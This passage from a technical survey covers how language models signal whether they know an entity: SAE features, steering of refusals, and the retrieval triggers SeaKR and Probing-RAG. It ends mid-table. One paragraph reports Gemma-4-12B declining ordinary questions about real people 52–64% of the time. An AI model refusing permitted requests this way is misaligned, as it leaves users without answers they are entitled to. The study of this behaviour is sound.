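A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder computes a number for every direction and sets that number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A direction together with its number is a feature, and the feature is active when the number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its number and adds up the results:

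*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*,

where *h* is the hidden state, *a*₁ is the first feature's activation, *d*₁ is its direction, and *b* is a constant vector. Training minimises

(squared distance between *h* and its reconstruction) + λ × (number of active features),

so the SAE learns to describe each hidden state accurately with few features, and λ sets the balance between accuracy and economy.

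*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, whose hidden states are 2,048 numbers long. The SAE has 32,768 features and describes each hidden state with 50 of them. When so few features are active at a time, many of them correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone. The descriptions are approximate, capturing about half of the variation in the hidden states.

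Unlike a probe, an SAE learns from ordinary text without labels. Researchers then look for features that match the distinction they care about. If they find one, the distinction was prominent enough in the hidden states for the SAE to learn it.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues collected almost 35,000 names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, along with facts about each. They had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and checked the answers. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. These labels contain some errors, because a model can complete a sentence correctly by chance or have learned only facts that the researchers didn't test.

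They then searched for features that distinguish the two groups:

1. Save the hidden state of the name's last token at each layer, and run it through that layer's SAE.
2. Leave out features that are active on more than 2% of random tokens, since those respond to much more than names.
3. For each remaining feature, subtract the share of unknown names on which it is active from the share of known names on which it is active. The result is its separation score for known names. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names.
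4. Compute the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and keep the lowest of the four. Choose the feature for which this lowest score is highest.

The last step rules out a feature that works very well for films but badly for cities. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types were also in the middle layers, and the other two models showed a similar pattern. For Gemma 2 2B, the procedure selected a known-name feature in layer 13 and an unknown-name feature in layer 15.

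Small changes to a name are enough to switch the model from its known-name feature to its unknown-name feature. The first is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the second on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

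| Share of songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The features respond in the right direction, but with Gemma 2 2B, a system that searched only when the unknown-name feature was active would not search for 47% of these songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in earlier text, which would explain some of the missed searches.

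The known-name features might also just track how predictable a token is, since the tokens of a famous name are easy to predict. For example, "Men" is a likely word after "12 Angry". Ferrando and colleagues measured the correlation between each feature's activation and the predictability of the token across a large sample of web text. All the correlations were below 0.07, and they concluded that predictability could not explain the features.

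This test is weaker than it looks because the known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens. Even if those tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, treating the feature as on or off would give a correlation of only about 0.08. The measured value was 0.067. The zero correlation for the same model's unknown-name feature is better evidence. A comparison restricted to names would have been more informative for both features.

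### Changing the features

Since an SAE describes a hidden state as a sum of directions, researchers can raise a feature's activation by adding more of its direction:

*h*(new) = *h* + *αd*.

This technique is called steering, and *α* sets its strength. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it responded to 100 questions about unknown names. They added the direction at the name's last token and at the tokens that end the user's message. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of these questions, as well as one about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-name feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

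The known-name feature had a weaker effect, reducing refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues also edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the direction contributes to them even when researchers don't add to it.

The pushes were very large, with *α* between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the hidden state. In one example, the question was where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200 it said it had no access to such information, and at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, although the players in the dataset play basketball. At 1,200 the reply began with a stray fragment of a word.

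Steering also affected how the models retrieve facts from their own weights. Each attention module is made up of many attention heads. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads attend to that token from the end of the prompt and retrieve facts about the named thing, which can influence the answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B made words such as "NBA" and "basketball" more likely.

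These later heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to the name, even for known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it. Ferrando and colleagues compared each effect with those of ten random features. The known-name feature raised attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models and more than seven in Llama. The unknown-name feature lowered it significantly more than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B lowered it more than nine.

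### From the base model to the chat model

A base model is trained only to continue text. Developers train it further to make a chat model, which learns to answer questions as an assistant and, in some cases, to decline questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma SAEs trained on the base model, yet the features those SAEs found controlled refusals in the chat model.

This suggests that the distinction between known and unknown names develops before a model learns to refuse, and that chat training then links it to refusal. The distinction helps a model predict ordinary text. After a familiar name, the model can use specific facts, but after an unfamiliar one it predicts better by spreading probability over plausible continuations. If the distinction does develop before refusal, models that never learned to refuse should also have it, and a retrieval probe could detect it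 in them.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described in more detail how such features control refusals in the company's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced which features activate or suppress others while the model processes a particular prompt.

In the first example, a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model. Features related to sport make the model more likely to name one, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them, and its response is an apology. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate the "can't answer" group, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names add to this effect.

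When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". Artificially raising the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When the same features were lowered for Jordan, the model's replies sometimes included words such as "Hypothetical".

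The circuit can also produce a false answer without any intervention. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Apparently, the model had given the false answer because recognising Karpathy's name turned off the default refusal, and it then produced a plausible guess. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

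The researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions required activations far above natural levels.

### Models that answer by default

Other models appear to work the opposite way. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure older facts, and events after its training data ended. It answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. It declined only questions about recent events, nearly all of which mentioned a year. It answered all the obscure older questions and got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong actor when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards.

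In the SAE for Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei found a feature that triggers the opening words of a refusal but no comparable feature for wrong answers. Kazei concludes that the model answers by default and gives a wrong answer when it lacks the fact. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to chat training. The evidence for Qwen comes from one small model and one imperfect SAE, which could have missed a feature for wrong answers.

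Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that a model can have a strong familiarity signal without refusing to answer. Four models answered one-sentence questions in Polish about real and invented athletes, writers, musicians and cities. Three of the four, Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B, never declined in 1,600 answers each, yet probes on their hidden states separated real names from invented ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Part of that signal may come from spelling, since a classifier given only short letter sequences reached 0.79.

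The fourth model, Gemma-4-12B, did decline questions, but its refusals depended on more than familiarity. It declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, and in 3% of those about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal. Refusals therefore don't reliably show whether a model needs to search, and a probe may be useful even in a model that never declines a question.

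### Information a probe can decode and information a model uses

Steering experiments seem to show that the model uses the information in its hidden states, which a probe cannot show. Brzezinka took the difference between the average hidden states for familiar and unfamiliar athletes in layer 30 of Gemma-4-12B and added or subtracted it during generation. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal, and at the strengths needed to change refusals they turned the output into nonsense.

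Still, Brzezinka doesn't claim that the model's own familiarity signal controls its refusals. A strong intervention can move a hidden state far outside its usual range and produce a behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two Gemma 2 2B features of Ferrando and colleagues within their normal range. They confirmed that the features separate known from unknown names and that strong steering with the unknown-name feature produces refusals. Then they paired questions about known and unknown names, copied the feature's value from one question to the other, and measured how much of the natural difference in refusals came with it:

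sufficiency = (refusals with the copied value − refusals without it) / (refusals for unknown names − refusals for known names).

Suppose a model refuses to answer 70% of questions about unknown names and 10% of those about known names, a difference of 60 points. If copying the unknown-name feature's value into the questions about known names raises the refusal rate from 10% to 16%, the feature accounts for 6 of the 60 points. Its sufficiency is therefore 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the feature fully produces the behaviour.

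Both published features transferred only a small fraction of the difference. Refusals rose substantially only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-name feature beyond the values it takes on ordinary questions. In another test, replacing a common name with a rare alias for the same thing made the model less accurate, and copying in the known-name feature's value from the common name did not restore the accuracy. A separate direction for refusing instructions, included as a control, passed the test, so the method can detect strong effects.

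Single SAE features may be too narrow to carry the whole signal, so Che and Li also tested the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value along this direction strongly affected refusals, but removing it had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had more effect than copying it in. Removal can have little effect if several parts of a model carry the same information, and copying in can have little effect if several parts have to act together. The familiarity signal is therefore probably spread over more of the network than one feature or direction. Consistent with this, Che and Li cite a replication on a Qwen model in which steering a single feature did not improve calibration, but removing several features together increased made-up answers.

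These results are compatible with the weight-editing experiment of Ferrando and colleagues, which removed the unknown-name direction from every layer and token. Che and Li changed the feature only at the name, so the direction could still contribute to refusals through other tokens in the prompt.

Kazei's experiments show that a steering effect can look complete but be mostly superficial. Pushing Qwen3-1.7B along its refusal direction made it start every answer to questions it had got wrong with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of". Only about a third of these answers became refusals, and in the rest the model went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its hidden states, produced about the same proportion of refusals, so the direction mainly controlled how the answer opened. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong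 answers, which suggests that the model had not been withholding facts it knew.

A retrieval probe can work even if the familiarity signal doesn't affect the model's output. Its influence on the output does matter for other purposes, such as training the model to decide when to search. If refusals depend only slightly on the signal, the model's search requests might not depend on it much either.

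### Recognising a name and knowing the fact

A more serious problem for retrieval is that a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to the question. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family. The models answered "Who is this person?" for 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. In every model, probes separated the famous names from the invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The table shows how many of the famous athletes each model described correctly in all five answers, under a strict standard and a lenient one that allowed harmless omissions.

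| Model | Correct, strict standard | Correct, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones, but it could rarely describe the famous ones without an error. Small models often identified the person correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Some failures under the strict standard were answers cut off by the length limit, so the lenient figures are probably fairer. Predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly was much harder than recognising famous names, and the probes' results varied widely between models.

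Facts also differ in how often they appear in training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that models' knowledge of the names of universities, museums, bridges and similar things increased strongly with their prominence, while knowledge of their founding dates increased only weakly. This fits the idea that a model has to see each fact often enough to learn it, however often it sees the name. Models also gave false founding years at rates of 37% to 47%, because almost any four-digit number looks plausible. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) points out that a model can recognise someone through one fact and still fail a test of another.

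Suppose a system searches only when the hidden state at a name indicates that the name is unfamiliar. One user writes, "About Frédéric Chopin: which instrument did he play?" Another writes, "About Frédéric Chopin: on which street did he first live in Paris?" The model processes text from left to right, and the two prompts are the same through "Chopin", so the hidden states there are identical. Any feature or probe that reads them gives the same score for both prompts, so the system must search for both questions or neither, whatever its threshold.

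Since Chopin is famous, the system would search for neither the instrument nor the street. Suppose the model has a 99% chance of naming the instrument with or without documents, but its chance of naming the street rises from 10% without them to 75% with them. With the same 0.1 penalty per search as in the earlier examples, the system misses a gain of 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 by not searching for the street. It would make the opposite mistake if asked which language an obscure Polish poet wrote in. It would search even though the model could probably guess the answer from the poet's name.

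If the name came at the end of the question, its hidden state could reflect what the user is asking, but Ferrando and colleagues selected their features for responding to names in general. A better approach is to read the hidden state after the whole question, as the correctness probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues do. Ferrando and colleagues also tried this in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, looking for features whose activation differed between questions the model answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly, excluding any it declined. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This feature is closer to what a retrieval system needs than the name features are, but it is far from reliable.

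None of these researchers tested a retrieval system. Ferrando and colleagues, the Anthropic team, Kazei, and Che and Li studied how models answer or decline questions without documents. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts*, Brzezinka proposed using a familiarity probe to send questions about obscure names to a search tool, but tested only how well the probe predicted wrong answers. For real names, its AUROC was 0.76 for Bielik-11B and 0.72 for PLLuM-12B. Measuring disagreement among five sampled answers did slightly better, at 0.81 and 0.78, but required generating all five before deciding whether to search. The questions asked only who a person was or what a place was, so the test did not cover obscure facts about famous names.

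## SeaKR: searching when repeated answers diverge inside the model

When a model gives several answers to the same question, researchers can measure how much they disagree from the model's hidden states instead of from the text. *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes a retrieval system that uses this measurement to decide when to search. Before each reasoning step, the model randomly samples 20 versions of the next sentence. The system then compares the hidden states at each version's end token, the marker the model outputs when it has finished. If the 20 hidden states differ enough, the system searches.

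SeaKR trains no probe, but Yao and colleagues needed labelled questions to choose its settings, including the threshold. They used 3,000 from the training set of Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and kept the same settings for every other dataset.

### Disagreement as a volume

SeaKR's score comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, who developed it to detect false answers. It starts with the dot product of every pair of hidden states. Arranged in a square table, these products form the Gram matrix, and its determinant is a single number that measures how far the vectors spread out. For two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is *c*, the matrix has 1 in both diagonal positions and *c* in the other two, so

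determinant = 1 × 1 − *c* × *c* = 1 − *c*².

When the two hidden states point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.99, the determinant is about 0.02. When the cosine is 0.2, the determinant is 0.96, so disagreement raises the score. *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are the two vectors. With more vectors, it is a squared volume.

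The plain determinant fails with larger samples, because it is zero whenever two of the vectors are identical. Ten samples with nine different answers and one repeat would look like perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding a small number *α* to each diagonal entry of the matrix, which is called regularization. They then take the logarithm and divide by the number of samples *K*:

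score = (1/*K*) log det(*G* + *αI*),

where *G* is the Gram matrix and *I* is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (They also centre each vector first, by subtracting the average of its numbers.) The table works through three invented cases with three vectors of length 1, *α* = 0.001 and logarithms to base 10. Unrelated answers have perpendicular vectors.

| Three sampled answers | Regularized determinant | Score |
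|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.000003 | −1.84 |
| Two the same, one unrelated | 0.002 | −0.90 |
| All unrelated | 1.003 | 0.00 |

With regularization, a repeated answer lowers the score without hiding the disagreement among the others.

Chen and colleagues tested the score on LLaMA-7B with ten samples per question, using the last token's hidden state from the middle layer. Its advantage was clearest on two datasets that supply a passage with each question. Its AUROC was 0.804 on CoQA and 0.815 on SQuAD, against 0.748 and 0.749 for a measure of how many words the sampled answers share. Closed-book questions matter more for deciding whether to search, and on those the score had little or no advantage over perplexity, which is based on the average probability of the answer's tokens. Its AUROC was 0.765 on Natural Questions, against 0.740 for perplexity, and 0.827 on TriviaQA, against 0.836.

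### Differences of wording

Comparing hidden states should make it possible to ignore differences in wording. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B whom the United States won its independence from, its samples included "britain", "england" and "great britain". The measure of shared words flagged the answer as probably false, but the hidden-state score did not, because at −2.23 it was below the cut-off of −1.74. The model presumably represents the three names similarly when they answer the same question.

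Wording still affects the score, as two other examples from the paper show. Asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying mass in Latin, the model named 1969 in nine of ten samples and 1965 in the other. Most samples gave little more than the year, but one was a full sentence, and the score was −1.59. Asked who said a line that echoes Dylan Thomas, the model named five different people, including Elvis Presley and Douglas MacArthur. The score was −1.61, which indicates slightly less uncertainty than for the question about Latin mass, even though the answers disagreed more.

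This sensitivity also matters for judging published results. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested several detectors with different grading methods. ROUGE, a common method, compares an answer's words with the reference's, so it can mark a long correct answer as wrong. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, the hidden-state score had an AUROC of 0.816 with ROUGE grades and 0.686 when a language model graded the answers. Simple statistics of answer length did about as well as some sophisticated detectors.

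The table gives AUROCs from the same re-test, averaged over three datasets, with a language model as the grader. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly those answers are spread across the groups.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state score | 0.686 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.712 |

Semantic entropy did best with both models, although it compares the answers as text. So if hidden states preserve meaning that the text loses, the hidden-state score doesn't make good use of it.

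### Errors the model repeats

A more basic weakness is that the score compares the samples only with one another. When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" every time, but the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. The score was −2.63, the same as for a question about the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor, which the model correctly answered with "electors" every time. Ten identical answers give ten nearly identical vectors whether the answer is true or false. A system that used this score to decide when to search would not look up the Stanley Cup record, although almost any page about it would correct the error.

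Chen and colleagues believed that extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer made it overconfident, so they tried to reduce the problem by cutting those values off. This raised the score's AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They tested semantic entropy rather than the determinant score, but both rely on disagreement between answers to detect mistakes. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.923 when the errors varied between samples and 0.522, close to guessing, when they were self-consistent. The AUROC of a probe trained on the hidden state at the end of the answer fell less, from 0.927 to 0.792, probably because the probe had learned from labelled mistakes what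 some confident errors look like.

In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common as models grew, while other errors became much rarer. If the pattern continues in newer models, a trigger based on disagreement would miss a growing share of their mistakes. But different models seldom make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the answer and combined a probe on the second model's hidden states with the original probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.792 to 0.847.

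### The search loop

SeaKR uses the determinant score to decide when to search, which passage to keep and which final answer to give:

1. Give the model the question and its reasoning so far, sample 20 versions of the next sentence, and compute the score. If the score is no higher than −6, continue without searching.
2. If the score is above −6, draft the next sentence, delete the tokens with low probability, and use the remaining words as the search query.
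3. Retrieve three passages. Add each one to the prompt in turn, sample again, and keep the passage that gives the lowest score. Write the next sentence with that passage in the prompt.
4. Repeat until the model announces a final answer or the system reaches its limit on searches.
5. Produce one answer from the reasoning steps already written and another by reasoning afresh from all the passages kept. Return the answer with the lower score.

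The query in step 2 depends on token probabilities, so the system does not rely on hidden states alone. The scores are negative because they are logarithms, and a score closer to zero means more disagreement.

One question in HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, is which of the film-makers Alejandro Jodorowsky and Philip Saville lived longer. SeaKR had already found Saville's dates. The model's draft of the next sentence gave Jodorowsky's birthday as 7 July 1929, and the score was −4.4, so the system searched. The top-ranked passage was about his trouble financing a film and gave a score of −4.37. The second gave his actual birthday, 17 February 1929, and lowered the score to −4.91, so SeaKR kept it. That score is still well above the search threshold, but SeaKR only compares the passages with one another and does not require the best one to bring the score below the threshold.

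SeaKR's final choice between answers can correct an early mistake. For a question about a fantasy film starring Sarah Bolger, the model named *Stormbreaker* in its first reasoning step and built the following steps on it. When the model reasoned again from the retrieved passages, it named the correct film, *The Spiderwick Chronicles*. This second answer had a lower score (−6.20, against an average of −4.73 for the original steps), so SeaKR returned it.

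Choosing passages this way comes closer to measuring retrieval gain than the search decision does, because it tests how each passage changes the model's uncertainty. But it happens after the search, and lower uncertainty does not guarantee a better answer. A misleading passage could make all 20 samples agree on the same false statement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also warns that standard uncertainty measures may not rise when the evidence contradicts the model's answer.

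### Results with LLaMA-2

Yao and colleagues ran SeaKR on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, with a keyword search over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They compared it with five other methods. Chain of thought (CoT) reasons step by step without searching, and IRCoT searches at every step. FLARE searches when the model writes tokens with low probability, and DRAGIN uses both token probabilities and the model's attention to decide when to search. Self-RAG trains the model to output a special token when it needs documents.

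The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer with the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer. The first three datasets contain multi-hop questions. For the other three, Yao and colleagues allowed at most one search per question.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | IIRC | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
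|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 22.3 | 27.5 | 17.3 | 18.7 | 48.6 | 13.6 |
| IRCoT | 26.5 | 30.4 | 21.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Self-RAG | 19.6 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 18.3 |
| FLARE | 21.3 | 22.1 | 16.4 | 35.9 | 60.3 | 28.3 |
| DRAGIN | 30.0 | 34.2 | 22.9 | 33.2 | 62.3 | 28.7 |
| SeaKR | 36.0 | 39.7 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 63.1 | 36.5 |

SeaKR had the best score on every dataset except Natural Questions, where Self-RAG had the advantage of training on similar questions. Its lead over DRAGIN was large on 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and SQuAD but under one point on IIRC and TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues attribute the small gain on IIRC to the numerical reasoning it requires, which a model of this size does badly.

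*QuCo-RAG* (2025) proposes a rival retrieval trigger based on the model's training text and includes SeaKR and DRAGIN as baselines on three sizes of the open model OLMo-2. SeaKR outperformed DRAGIN in five of the six comparisons, and DRAGIN did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA with the largest model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues independently re-tested SeaKR alongside many other uncertainty methods.

### How much the decision to search contributes

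The systems also differ in how they choose passages and produce final answers, so these comparisons cannot show whether the hidden-state trigger explains SeaKR's lead. Yao and colleagues therefore changed one component at a time and tested each version on 500 questions per dataset. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Version of SeaKR | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
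| Full system | 37.8 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Search at every step | 35.7 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Keep the search engine's first passage | 35.0 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| Replace the score with length-normalized entropy | 36.0 | 37.5 | 34.8 |
| Replace the score with the model's own statement | 33.9 | 37.3 | 34.2 |

The second row shows the effect of choosing when to search. Searching at every step instead lowered F1 by 2.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 0.5 on HotpotQA and 0.3 on Natural Questions. Taking the search engine's first passage instead of re-ranking lowered it by 2.8, 1.5 and 1.1 points, so re-ranking contributed more than choosing when to search on all three datasets.

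By exact match, which requires the answer to agree with the reference word for word, the full system got 12 more questions right than constant searching on 2WikiMultiHopQA, three more on HotpotQA and one more on Natural Questions. The last two gaps, each out of 500 questions, could easily be chance. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trigger and re-ranking contributed about equally by exact match, adding 12 and 11 correct answers respectively.

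Yao and colleagues' ablation suggests that most of SeaKR's large lead over IRCoT comes from something other than skipping searches, although they interpret the lead as support for searching selectively. Even when it searched at every step, SeaKR scored 35.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while IRCoT, which also searches at every step, scored 26.5. SeaKR's figure comes from a sample and IRCoT's from the full dataset, but the full SeaKR system's scores on the two differed by only 1.8 points. Re-ranking explains part of the lead, and differences in the prompts, search queries and final choice of answer may explain the rest.

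The last two rows of the table replace the hidden-state score with measures based on the model's output. Length-normalized entropy also uses several sampled answers but averages the negative log probability of their tokens. It lowered F1 by 1.8, 0.6 and 1.3 points. Asking the model whether it knew enough to answer did worse still, though on HotpotQA it was only 0.8 points behind the full system. These rows do not isolate the effect of the score on when to search, because SeaKR also uses it to choose passages and final answers. On Natural Questions, length-normalized entropy did worse than a version that always searched but still used the hidden-state score to choose the passage, so some of its disadvantage may come from re-ranking.

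Replacing LLaMA-2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct raised SeaKR's F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 37.8 to 48.1. The system therefore works with a better model, but without a comparison to a version that always searches, we can't tell whether the trigger became more or less useful.

### The cost of twenty samples

SeaKR generates 20 sentences to decide whether to search. If it searches, it generates another 60 to test the three passages, so one reasoning step can require 80 samples before the model writes the sentence it will keep. A probe on the question requires no samples. Using fewer samples would save computation, but Yao and colleagues got the best results with 10 to 25, and Chen and colleagues found that their score improved until about 15 and then levelled off.

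Yao and colleagues generate the 20 samples in parallel, which they report takes about as long as generating one, and they ran all their experiments on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. But the samples still use computing capacity that a busy server could use for other requests. When the search is a keyword search over a local copy of Wikipedia, generating 20 samples may well take more computation than the search they are meant to avoid. The ablation measured only accuracy, not the number of searches saved, so the case for the trigger in that setting depends on its small gains in accuracy. Skipping searches could be worth the extra sampling when the search service is slow or expensive.

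## Probing-RAG: checking each draft answer before searching again

Probing-RAG decides whether to search from a single draft answer, while SeaKR generates 20 versions of a sentence to make that decision. The language model writes a short rationale and an answer, and probes predict from the draft's hidden states whether the answer is right. If they predict that it is wrong, the system searches, the model writes a new draft using the retrieved passages, and the probes check that draft too. The probes are trained on graded answers, so they may also catch some errors that SeaKR's score misses because the model would repeat them in every sample. Baek and colleagues released the paper in 2024 and published it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025.

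### From draft to answer

Baek and colleagues did most of their analysis on Gemma-2B, a small open model with 18 layers. They trained a separate probe for each of layers 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The system works as follows:

1. Give the model the question with four worked examples, and have it write a rationale followed by an answer.
2. At each of the five layers, average the hidden states over all the tokens of the rationale and answer, and rescale the average to a standard range.
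3. Pass each average to that layer's probe, a neural network with one hidden layer. The probe outputs two scores, one for searching and one for stopping.
4. Add up the five search scores and the five stop scores. If the search total plus a threshold θ is greater than the stop total, search. Otherwise, return the answer.
5. To search, combine the question, the rationale and the answer into a query, and retrieve five passages by keyword search. Have the model write a new draft with the passages in the prompt, and go back to step 2. Later queries also include the passages already retrieved.

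The loop ends when a draft passes or the system reaches its search limit. If the search scores add up to 1.8 and the stop scores to 2.3, the system stops when θ is 0. It searches when θ is 1, because adding θ raises the search total to 2.8. Raising θ therefore leads to more searches. Adding the scores also gives more weight to a probe with a clear prediction than to one that is nearly undecided.

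One HotpotQA question asks under which US vice president Alfred Balk was secretary of a committee on the employment of minority groups in the news media. Gemma-2B's first draft did not pass the check, so the system searched using the question and the draft as its query, and the model wrote a second draft from the passages. After three searches, the model correctly answered Nelson Rockefeller, but its rationale contained errors. The model wrote that Vice President Rockefeller had set up the committee in 1972, two years before he took that office, and that Balk had chaired it. Only the final answer is graded, so a draft with a faulty rationale can still count as correct.

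### Training on graded drafts

The training questions came from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The model drafted an answer to each question twice, once without documents and once with retrieved passages. Baek and colleagues labelled a draft "stop" if its answer was right and "search" if it was wrong. After balancing the two labels equally, they had 26,060 training examples.

For example, without documents, the model answered that "Shut Up, Make Love", by the band Poison, came out in 1990. The reference answer is 2000, so the draft got the label "search". On another question, about whether two New York buildings were both used for real estate, the model answered wrongly even with passages to read. That draft also got the label "search", although an earlier search had not helped.

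The probes learn to predict whether a draft answer is wrong, rather than whether retrieval would improve it, which later systems try to predict directly. Each training label depends only on whether that one draft is right, so if the model answers a question wrongly both with and without documents, both drafts get the label "search". Baek and colleagues suggest that using both kinds of draft helps the probes learn when retrieval improves accuracy, but the training never compares the two drafts of a question. The drafts with documents are useful because, from the second round on, the probes have to check answers that the model based on passages, and these may have different hidden states from answers it gave from memory.

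Most of the individual probes classified about 70% of test drafts correctly, where guessing would get 50% if the test drafts were as evenly balanced as the training ones. Combining the probes helped only a little. In a test of different sets of layers, the system's accuracy averaged 35.2% with only the layer-6 probe and 35.5% with all five. Training the probes on 1,000 examples instead of 26,060 lowered the system's average accuracy only from 35.8% to 34.5%. This small drop could mean that the signal is easy to learn, or that the system's accuracy doesn't depend much on how good the probes are.

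### Results on five datasets

Baek and colleagues tested the system on 500 questions from each of five datasets: the three training datasets and two multi-hop datasets not used in training, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They compared it with FLARE and DRAGIN, the two systems from the SeaKR tests that rely on token probabilities. They also compared it with *Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024), in which a separate language model reads the question and predicts whether it needs no search, one search or several. The table gives averages over the five datasets and the total number of searches for all 2,500 questions.

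| Method | Gemma-2B: accuracy | Gemma-2B: exact match | Gemma-2B: searches | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 29.2% | 19.0% | 0 | 24.4% | 17.6% |
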